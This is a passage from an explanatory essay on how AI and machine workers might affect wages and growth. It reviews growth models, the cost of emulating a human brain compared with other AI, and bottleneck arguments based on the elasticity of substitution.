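- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

The last case is a reason not to read too much into early wage data, because either a collapse or a rise in wages could be temporary.

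### How low wages would go

Even if wages fall to the cost of a copy, that cost might not be low. Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that if a robot can do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, firms will bid up the price of electricity. This is his objection to the common intuition that nobody would then pay a decent wage for the same work. Similarly, the $50,000 machine in the example above still earns $41,000 a year at the end, because investors can get an 82% return elsewhere and won't buy a machine that earns less.

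In that example, cutting the price of a machine worker by a factor of ten only about halves the wage, because each one also needs equipment, which hasn't become cheaper.

Trammell compares the arrival of machine workers to population growth. If capital grows in proportion, adding workers need not make each one less productive. Wages fall more reliably if the supply of something like land or minerals can't grow, leaving less for each worker, or if investors stop equipping people because factories without people are a better use of the money. Both situations seem fairly plausible. In the revised version of their survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production robustly raises growth and lowers labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall.

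Trammell also disputes how far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The two calculate the fall by taking an equation that fits today's economy and adjusting it until machines are perfect substitutes for people. The many possible adjustments give arbitrarily different wages, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the one they chose. The objection doesn't undermine the idea of a race, but it makes the size of the simulated wage collapse a weak forecast.

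Restrepo reaches the most optimistic conclusion about wages. In his model, a worker eventually earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet total wages end up at least as high as in an economy without AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, it would be efficient for them to leave.

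This argument works only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. In the worked example, people who wanted to leave would need buildings and equipment, and would have to outbid investors who can earn 82% by using them with machines. This is why wages there fall from $100,000 to $41,000 even though doubling every input doubles output. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers are in a partly automated economy and may already earn more than they would without machines. They are much less confident than he is that workers would benefit.

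### What determines growth in the models

The models agree that machine workers would speed up growth a lot, but their numbers depend heavily on what each economist assumed. In Hanson's 2001 model, the growth rate is

$$g = \frac{g_A + a\,g_H + m\,d}{1-\beta-m}$$

General technology improves at g_A = 1% a year and the human population grows at g_H = 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, so d, the rate at which they fall, is about 35% a year. Human labour receives a share a of output, computers receive m, and other capital receives β. Before machines can replace people, a is 0.25, m is 0.02 and β is 0.5, so output grows 4.3% a year. Afterwards the share of human labour moves to computers, so a is 0 and m is 0.27. Growth rises to an instantaneous rate of 45% a year, which compounds to 57% over a full year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If 5% of output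 still went to jobs that only humans can do, output would double every 27 months.

Most of this acceleration comes from the assumed fall in computer prices. If prices fell by only 8% a year, output would take about five years to double. If they stopped falling, growth would stay at about 4.3% after machine workers arrived. Thompson and colleagues show that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. They expect the parallel chips used for AI to run into the same physical limits, though these chips have kept improving for longer.

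Hanson deliberately chose conservative assumptions. He assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, and that growth would not speed up technology. When he let technology improve with production experience instead, the results became much more extreme. Lowering the share of human labour from 25% to 24.1% cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24% the model no longer had a steady growth rate. Because small changes affect the results so much, the model can show that very fast growth is possible but is a poor guide to the actual rate.

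In Korinek and Suh's model, growth settles at 18% a year after full automation. This follows directly from

$$g = \frac{A - \rho - \delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5 - 0.04 - 0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

where A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year once machines can do everything. The other terms are people's impatience (ρ), the rate at which capital wears out (δ) and their reluctance to put off consumption (η). If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. Nobody has observed A in an economy where machines do all the work, so 18% is best treated as an illustration.

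Output in Restrepo's production model grows at the same rate as computing power, and faster if AI also does research. He concludes that growth need not explode, because that would require computing power to explode. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, and Thompson and colleagues point out that this leaves out much of what matters during the transition. In the example of the self-financing machines, the stock grows quickly because the machines earn the money to build more of themselves. Restrepo's result is therefore evidence against explosive growth only if there is a separate reason to expect computing power to grow slowly.

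Fast growth might not require machines to do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost and humans concentrate on the remaining 10%. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.5, within the range economists have estimated for capital and labour. Output then rises 100-fold. This is a one-time increase, but it would produce explosive growth for a while unless it took much longer than a decade. However, the calculation assumes practically unlimited machine work on the automated tasks, and they estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

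Both broad reviews end with considerable uncertainty. Davidson gives a probability of more than one third that AI able to replace human workers would push growth of world output above 30% a year, and more than 10% that this will happen by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century, which implies better than even odds of explosive growth if the automation happens. They all agree that growth models mostly predict explosive growth, but they are unsure whether the models leave out something important.

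### The case for doubling every month

None of these models gives a doubling time as short as a month. With the assumptions of the worked example, and owners reinvesting half of their income, doubling that fast would require a machine worker to cost about $700 and still earn about $11,000 a year, repaying its price in about three weeks. Factories would also have to turn the reinvested money into new machines and equipment almost immediately.

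Hanson's first argument for a monthly doubling of the economy is that today's manufacturing technology could copy itself within weeks or months. In a passage quoted in Caplan's review on Bet On It, he says some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in around three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks.

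Caplan grants that this argument has "superficial appeal", but replies with his list of bottlenecks. Another problem is that the half a printer can make is probably the easy half. The rest may include motors and electronics made in much larger and slower factories. If those parts took 100 times as long to make as the printed ones, copying the printer would take ten months. An economy also has to copy its mines, power stations and chip plants, and the slowest essential part limits how fast the whole can double. Hanson's argument does show that nothing about manufacturing in general requires doubling times of decades, but it gives little reason to expect a doubling time of one month rather than one year.

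Davidson answers Caplan's objection directly, but for the less extreme forecast of 30% annual growth. He notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, that some businesses grow by 30%, and that a single country willing to remove the bottlenecks would be enough. He puts the chance that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth below one half. The comparisons with China and businesses are only moderately reassuring, because China was catching up with existing technology and a fast-growing business can hire people and buy supplies from the rest of the economy. They don't support doubling every month, which is about 90 times as fast as China's economy doubled.

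In his second argument, Hanson extrapolates from history. The farming economy grew much faster than the foraging economy, and the industrial economy grew much faster still. If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, the economy will double every week to month. Hanson calls this a weak clue, but one of the few concrete ones available. Caplan says the argument has "no appeal at all", again relying on his assumption about fantastic claims.

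Caplan could have rejected the estimate without such a strong assumption. Three eras contain only two jumps, and two past ratios are very weak evidence for the size of a third. The data on ancient output are also very uncertain, and history may not consist of separate jumps at all. A smooth curve fits the estimates of world output since 10,000 BC fairly well, and it has no next era with its own doubling time. If the curve is extended forward, output approaches infinity by 2047, which mostly shows how unreliable such curves can be outside the range of the data.

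Hanson's extrapolations have varied a lot. His 2001 paper cites a 1998 projection of his, whose median prediction was that around 2025 the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years. He stressed that the uncertainty was large. At the end of 2026, the world economy still takes more than 20 years to double. In another 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson used a theory of how savings limit investment and put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away.

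## What it costs to run an emulated brain

The growth models above give very fast growth only if machine workers are cheap, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a cost of about $15,000 each. But a 2026 estimate implies that running one emulated human on current chips would cost about $350 million a year, and nobody yet knows how to make one. Chips are getting cheaper quickly, so this cost may fall. Competition from other kinds of AI will probably be a longer-lasting problem for emulation.

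### Where brain emulation stands

The largest complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, or connectome, is of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Unlike an earlier map of a female fly's brain, it includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

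In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems presented a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom off virtual dust and then ate. The company initially called it a full brain emulation, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that control turning, walking, grooming or feeding in real flies. Real flies have over 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Separately trained controllers then work out how to move the legs. The team chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and what the simulated fly sees barely affects what it does.

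The male fly connectome prompted many online videos in which fly brains seemed to play video games or trade cryptocurrency. Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the Beat Saber video said the program was overtrained on a single music track, and it makes little use of what the fly sees. In some other demonstrations, a flexible learning program added on top of the connectome produces most of the behavior.

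More generally, Mineault argues that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. The 2024 brain model that Eon started from gives every neuron the same properties and scales every connection by a single number, found by trial and error. It is impressive that such a crude model produces feeding and grooming. But a fly's behaviour depends heavily on wiring that is similar from fly to fly, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Success with flies is therefore only weak evidence that the same approach would work for people.

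The most important missing knowledge for brain emulation is how brains learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, divides emulation into scanning a brain and knowing the rules by which its neurons compute and change. Researchers understand fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds, but not how synapses, the connections between neurons, change over hours and days. To find out, they would need to follow individual synapses in a living brain, but the methods that show that much detail destroy the tissue.

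An emulation without these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. Most jobs require remembering instructions given hours earlier, so it would fail Sandberg and Bostrom's test of filling a normal human role, however accurate the scan was.

### From synapses to dollars

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed to emulate it at two levels of detail. In their simpler scenario, a neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the "moderately complex" scenario, each neuron has five compartments with their own electrical equations, and its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Neither scenario includes long-term learning or neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave.

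The LessWrong estimate starts from the moderately complex scenario. Its author used Anthropic's Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the details of the chip count. The program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at a cost of about 80,000 arithmetic operations per synapse per second. The synapses together need

$$1.7\times10^{14} \times 8\times10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

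operations a second, and the neurons add only about 2%. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of these operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take 209,000 chips.

Zanichelli and colleagues made running an emulation look easier by comparing it with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100 chips have a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second, enough for seven emulations. But reaching that peak depends on circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and djbinder points out that a brain simulation can't use them because the brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular.

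Several changes then bring the number of chips down:

- Adding long-term learning first makes things worse. It roughly doubles the arithmetic and raises the memory needed to about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes).
- Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so the program can ignore a synapse until a signal reaches it. This cuts the total arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50.
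- Storing numbers less precisely speeds up the arithmetic and cuts memory to about 3.5 petabytes.
- Deleting the weakest synapses might cut memory to 2 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work properly afterwards.

After these changes, memory determines the cost. djbinder estimates that the arithmetic needs about 5,000 chips, but this appears to count the saving from lower precision twice, and correcting it would bring the number closer to 10,000. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 2 petabytes takes roughly 20,000 of them, which costs $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. The full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

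Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, also gives a figure of 20,000 chips in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The agreement is only weak confirmation, because his figure is for the simplest kind of neuron and djbinder relied mainly on the earlier report.

An emulation might run somewhat faster than a human. The chips simulate brain time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and have to finish each step before starting the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. The neurons' equations take about 11 of those, and the chips can use the rest to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the equations. An hour of emulated work would therefore cost between $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed, which is 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a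 senior professional costs.

Even human speed is optimistic compared with existing simulations. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. According to Schons, they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have and extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan. Even with these simplifications, the simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, mainly because of delays in passing signals between chips. At $2 per chip-hour, simulating one hour of brain activity this way would cost about $3.4 million.

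### When an emulation would cost less than a professional

If c is the present cost of an hour of emulated work, w is what a human charges and h is the time in which computing costs halve, the two become equal after

$$t = h\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{c}{w}\right)$$

years. Closing a 40-fold gap takes 5.3 halvings, and closing a 200-fold gap takes 7.6. With one halving every 2.5 years, emulated work would match the professional's price in roughly 13 to 19 years.

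Costs have recently fallen faster than that. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the processing power a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, so costs halved every 1.7 years. At that rate, the gap would close in 9 to 13 years.

But if memory determines the number of chips, the right measure is memory rather than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024 that had about 42,000 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. An Epoch AI hardware study that Longterm Wiki reproduces finds that memory per chip doubles about every four years. At that rate, the gap would take 21 to 31 years to close if the price of a chip stayed the same. This is probably too pessimistic, because a company that wanted to sell emulations could design chips with more memory and less processing power.

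The last column of the table shows what an hour at human speed would cost in 2048, starting from $40,000 in 2026.

| Costs halve every | Corresponding trend | Years until emulated work costs $200 an hour | Cost in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | Processing power per dollar since 2023 | 9–13 | $5 |
| 2.5 years | A slower fall in costs | 13–19 | $90 |
| 4 years | Memory per chip, at constant chip prices | 21–31 | $880 |

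Schons thinks the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s on what he calls optimistic assumptions, and possibly 20 to 50 years later. If costs fall along either of the two faster trends, an emulation would cost less to run than a professional costs to employ by the time anyone could make one. So the present cost of $40,000 an hour is a fairly weak argument against large economic effects in the long run.

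The argument would be stronger if emulation came early. If very capable AI helped scientists finish an emulation by 2032, running it for an hour at human speed would cost about $3,500 even on the fastest trend. On the two faster trends, it would also take five to seven years longer to compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour than with one who costs $200. It would take longer still if other machines had already pushed wages down towards the cost of running a copy.

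### How much depends on the amount of detail

The estimates above assume that the emulation has to simulate five compartments of every neuron. Nobody knows whether that is too much detail or too little. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biology the emulation has to include, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirements "radically uncertain". At the top of that range, one emulation would need about 10¹⁶ H100s, which would be impractical.

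The cost would be far lower at the bottom of the range. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for matching the brain's performance at tasks. Between 1 and 15 H100s could do that, depending on how well the software uses them.

| What the machine computes | Operations a second | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
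| Whatever the brain's tasks require (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1–15 | $2–30 |
| Detailed neurons with learning and all the savings above | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The same neurons without learning or savings | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 400,000–1,000,000 | $0.8–2 million |

The last row needs more than 209,000 chips because reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second takes longer than the arithmetic.

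Carlsmith's figure is a reasonable guide to the cost of an artificial brain, but probably not of an emulation. It holds only if someone has found software that does what the brain does without copying all of its details. Fifteen H100s have only 1.2 terabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of what is needed to store one person's synapses. Much cheaper arithmetic would therefore not make emulation cheap unless engineers also found a far more compact way to describe a brain.

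The assumed amount of detail also affects how many emulated workers the world could run. djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which together could run about 2,000 emulations. The largest known data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, could run 75. Erdil and Besiroglu's upper limit was much higher, at 100 million simulated workers on the computing hardware of a few years ago, mainly because they assumed far less computing per worker. With that assumption, a surge in the labour supply is conceivable, but 2,000 extra workers would not noticeably affect the economy.

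### Competition from other AI

An emulation also has to compete with AI that doesn't copy a brain. A leading language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An emulated person would need several hours, at $40,000 an hour. djbinder estimates that the emulation would be around a million times as expensive.

This comparison somewhat favors the language model, because it assumes that the model's first draft is as good as the person's and leaves out checking and revision. It might be fairer to compare different uses of the same chips. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if future models need 100 chips each. Even then, the emulation would be the better use of the chips only if it could get more done than 200 copies of the model, and it's hard to think of ordinary office work where it could.

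Falling chip prices would not close this gap, since they make both kinds of machine cheaper. The designers of other AI can also replace inefficient methods with better ones. The brain evolved under tight physical constraints, and much of what it computes has little to do with abstract thought. The builders of a faithful emulation have to copy the inefficient parts too, because they don't know which parts matter.

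Developers could try to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. It might reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but capturing how someone learns and changes over months could require running the expensive full emulation for months to produce the training data.

Other AI would probably also arrive first. The LessWrong post expects human-level general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Even if that AI took over emulation research, the work would probably take at least a year. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments, and mouse tests and a human scan would take months more. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up software, since most of the work involves handling tissue.

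*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that if researchers solved half of the problems, developers could use the resulting knowledge of the brain to improve other AI before anyone had produced an emulation. The post by djbinder suggests that neuroscience would add only about 3% to the pace of AI progress. Few of the ideas behind recent AI came from neuroscience, which makes this low estimate more plausible.

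If these arguments are right, emulation would add little to the economy, even if artificial brains in general changed it a great deal, because employers would already have cheaper machines for almost every job. This weakens Hanson's case for emulation more than his forecast of fast growth, since his argument about factories copying themselves applies to any machine that can do human work. Caplan's bottlenecks also apply to both emulations and other machines.

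The conclusion depends on other AI continuing to improve. If it stopped improving at tasks that skilled people do well, emulation might be the only way to copy those people's abilities, since its builders wouldn't have to understand how the abilities work. Such a stall looks fairly unlikely given the pace of AI progress in 2026. A worldwide ban on developing other AI could have a similar effect, but djbinder estimates about a 1% chance that such a ban happens and emulations are useful under it.

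### Medicine and the preservation of particular people

Most advocates of brain emulation argue for it on grounds other than cheap labour. Schons first hoped that emulation would make advanced AI safer, but he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast. He now puts more weight on the benefits to science and medicine. An emulation would let researchers change any part of a realistic brain and observe the result, which they can't do with a patient. They could also run some experiments on a computer first, for instance in mental health research.

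He also thinks the main obstacles are shrinking. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and require $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, because scientists can expand tissue before imaging it, use protein labels to tell neurons apart, and correct most tracing errors with AI. Some medical benefits might not require emulation. Januszewski and Jain hope that wiring maps will help researchers understand Alzheimer's, depression and schizophrenia, even though modelling a whole human brain "remains out of reach".

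Testing drugs on an emulation would be demanding. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a neuromodulator, and neither of Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios includes neuromodulators. The drugs also take weeks to work, so the emulation would need realistic long-term changes in its synapses. Even without this extra detail, emulating six weeks of one patient's brain activity would cost $8–40 million at present prices. That is far too much for routine testing, but it might be worth paying if a few runs could reliably show, before large trials begin, that a drug will fail.

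Cheaper models might also do some of this work. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about how useful and feasible this is. The model would learn patterns in brain activity without reproducing individual neurons, so it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. It might still be enough for some medical questions, such as which patients will respond to a treatment.

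Other AI is least able to replace brain emulation when the goal is to preserve a particular person, because a language model lacks any memories the person never wrote down. But preserving a person also requires the most accurate emulation. According to djbinder, small errors in the rules for learning could change someone's personality much as long-term drug use can. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

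The cost of scanning matters much more for preserving a person than for labour. The LessWrong post puts a human scan at perhaps $4 billion with an optimised version of current methods, and the process destroys the brain. An employer could spread that cost over a million copies of one excellent worker, at $4,000 each, but someone who wanted to preserve a parent would have to pay all of it. Running the emulation continuously would then cost about $45,000 a year at the lowest 2048 price in the table above, and nearly $800,000 at the middle one.

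## Why plentiful thinking may run into other shortages

Even if artificial brains made thinking almost free, a building firm with only one crane would put up buildings about as slowly as before, however many brilliant architects it had. Most economists who expect artificial brains to have a modest effect rely on some version of this argument. The shortage of cranes limits growth less if thinking can easily replace them or if firms can quickly make more.

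### A thousand times as much thinking

A common way to put numbers on the argument is the production function

$$Y = \left[(1-a)K^{\rho} + aL^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

In this section, L is thinking work, whether people or machines do it, and K is every other input to production, such as equipment, energy, land and manual work. The weight a sets how important thinking is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between L and K.

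Let K and L both start at 1, with a at 0.5. Output is then 1, and thinking earns half of all income. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and a thousandfold increase in thinking raises output to

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.998$$

So output only about doubles. The term for thinking is now close to zero in the denominator, and no further increase in thinking can take output past 2. If σ is 1, the function becomes the square root of KL, and the same thousandfold increase multiplies output by about 32.

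| σ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | no limit |

These results all hold K fixed at 1. With σ at 0.5 and practically unlimited thinking, output is 2K. If K grows by 3% a year, so does output, and the artificial brains have raised output once without changing its growth rate. But if they helped people expand K by 30% a year, output would also grow by 30% a year, even though σ is well below 1. In the earlier example of machines whose earnings buy more machines, growth stayed at about 41% because investors could buy more equipment along with them. Forecasting modest growth therefore requires assuming both that σ is low and that some essential part of K is slow to expand.

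### Why fast-improving industries shrink

Industries that improve quickly tend to shrink as a share of spending, so the slow ones increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. His standard example of a slow industry was the string quartet.

Coey (2025), a post on Dominic Coey's website, explains the mechanism with an economy that makes only houses and code, which people want in equal amounts. At first, half of the workforce builds houses and half writes code. As programmers become more productive, the economy needs fewer of them, and the others move into building. Because the number of builders can at most double, output rises towards twice its starting level and growth falls towards zero, however fast programming improves.

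The growth rate of such an economy is

$$g = s_C\,g_C + s_H\,g_H$$

where s is each industry's share of spending and g is how fast its productivity improves. If programming improves by 50% a year and code takes 10% of spending, it adds five percentage points to growth. Once code has become so cheap that it takes only 1%, the same improvement adds half a point. In the first example, with σ at 0.5, the thousandfold increase in thinking would cut its share of income from 50% to 0.1%.

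Something like this has happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this fall if σ is below 1. But the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, so new uses for a technology can outweigh its falling price for some years.

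Coey mainly argues that low measured growth could hide a huge improvement in people's lives. When the price of code collapses, statisticians give it less weight, so producing much more of it adds little to measured growth. He compares this to artificial lighting, which became far better and cheaper with little visible effect on GDP. This seems right, and it should affect how people feel about a forecast of 2.5% growth. But if a family had unlimited free tutoring, legal advice and films, but the same house, food and car as before, few people would say its economy was doubling every month.

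Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They wanted to explain why growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant for most of the 20th century, even though machines have been taking over tasks for 200 years. They argue that automation has two opposing effects when σ is below 1. Each newly automated task shifts income towards the owners of machines. But as machines accumulate, the things they make get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which shifts income back to workers.

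In their main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth is steady. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income because the shrinking set of tasks they do becomes more valuable. Growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

This example shows that nearly complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth, not that ordinary growth is likely. The two effects balance only if automation happens at the right pace and some tasks always remain for people. Aghion and colleagues write that economists don't know enough to say whether the pace will be right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, The Unjournal's set of evaluations of the paper, Trammell points out that automating all production and all research in the same model would lead to infinite output in a finite time,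 which he thinks could have been the headline result. Another reviewer, Benzell, recalls a summary of the argument for bottlenecks: there can always be more capital per person, but not more people per person. Artificial brains would come close to supplying more people per person, at least for work that doesn't need a body.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel Prize-winning Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether economic data show any sign of an approaching "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. He concluded that the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs, which is again a question about σ.

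In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes one of the simulations. In it, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation never changes, because capital earns a rising share of income.

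An economy on this path should show early signs. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should be rising and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%, but Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing. Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of six such predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the forum summary takes to mean not before 2100.

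The tests are decent evidence that ordinary computers were not about to cause explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about artificial brains, because a machine that nobody has built can't affect today's productivity figures. The early signs might also be subtle. If capital became 10% more effective each year, it would be ten times as effective after about 24 years. With σ at 1.25, its share of income would by then have risen only from a third to about 44%. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the actual share rose by a similar amount, from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but Benzell argues that the increase in measured capital income is really an increase in profits, and productivity growth has not sped up as it should have.

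### Weak links since 1950

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much scarce inputs, which they call weak links, have held back growth. Their data cover the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and the computer, car, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over roughly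 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

One study found that machines got better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. In the sector it examined, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving at the actual rate.

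These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was really half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The results are also preliminary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Their simplest calculation about the future asks what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks earn a share s of income, output is multiplied by

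$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Assuming all thinking work earns a third of GDP, making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by about 19% if σ is 0.3, 50% if σ is 0.5, and nearly 240% if σ is 0.75.

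The 19% is the closest thing in their paper to a forecast for cheap artificial brains without robots, but it's almost certainly too low, because it assumes that everyone who used to think for a living produces nothing. If they instead took up the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the supply of other labour would double under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions about income shares, and the gain would be about 48%. If investors then doubled the buildings and equipment too, output would be 2.4 times its original level. That would be a large gain, but still a level effect, and retraining half of the workforce could take many years.

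Jones and Tonetti also simulated a gradual process in which automation leads to more ideas and more ideas lead to more automation. They considered two speeds:

- Machines keep improving as they have in business overall. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate.
- Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

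Infinite income is impossible, so a prediction of it means that the model stops being useful before then. In his slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones raises the growth rate in the fast case to 13%, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". The slow case has barely changed between versions.

The 13% makes even the slow case look more reassuring than it is. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly automation and ideas reinforce each other, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in a single number. Growth explodes if that number is above 1. In the slow case it is 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year, although getting there would take far longer than a lifetime. By their approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the number to about 1.3. So the forecast of slow growth for several decades seems fairly robust if automation continues at its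 past pace, but the longer-term forecast depends on small differences that nobody can measure well.

### Is the past a good guide to σ?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on studies of how easily machines can replace workers. A review of these studies found an average of 0.3, and recent estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper limits on σ, because part of the measured substitution comes from firms automating new tasks.

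These studies compare firms, industries or years in which the price or quantity of an input differed moderately. Small changes reveal little about the effects of a huge one. In the example at the start of this section, 10% more thinking raises output by 4.8% if σ is 0.5 and by 4.9% if σ is 1 or 2. Economists can estimate σ better by looking at shares of income, but they still have to assume that σ stays the same when an input becomes a thousand times as plentiful, which nobody has seen happen to thinking.

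σ could also change because people want it to. When something essential becomes very expensive, anyone who finds a substitute can make a fortune. Coey's example is Baumol's own string quartet: a live performance takes as much labour as ever, but recordings now give most listeners something close to it for almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti's history can be read the same way. The combine harvester replaced dozens of farm workers, and robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting in car factories.

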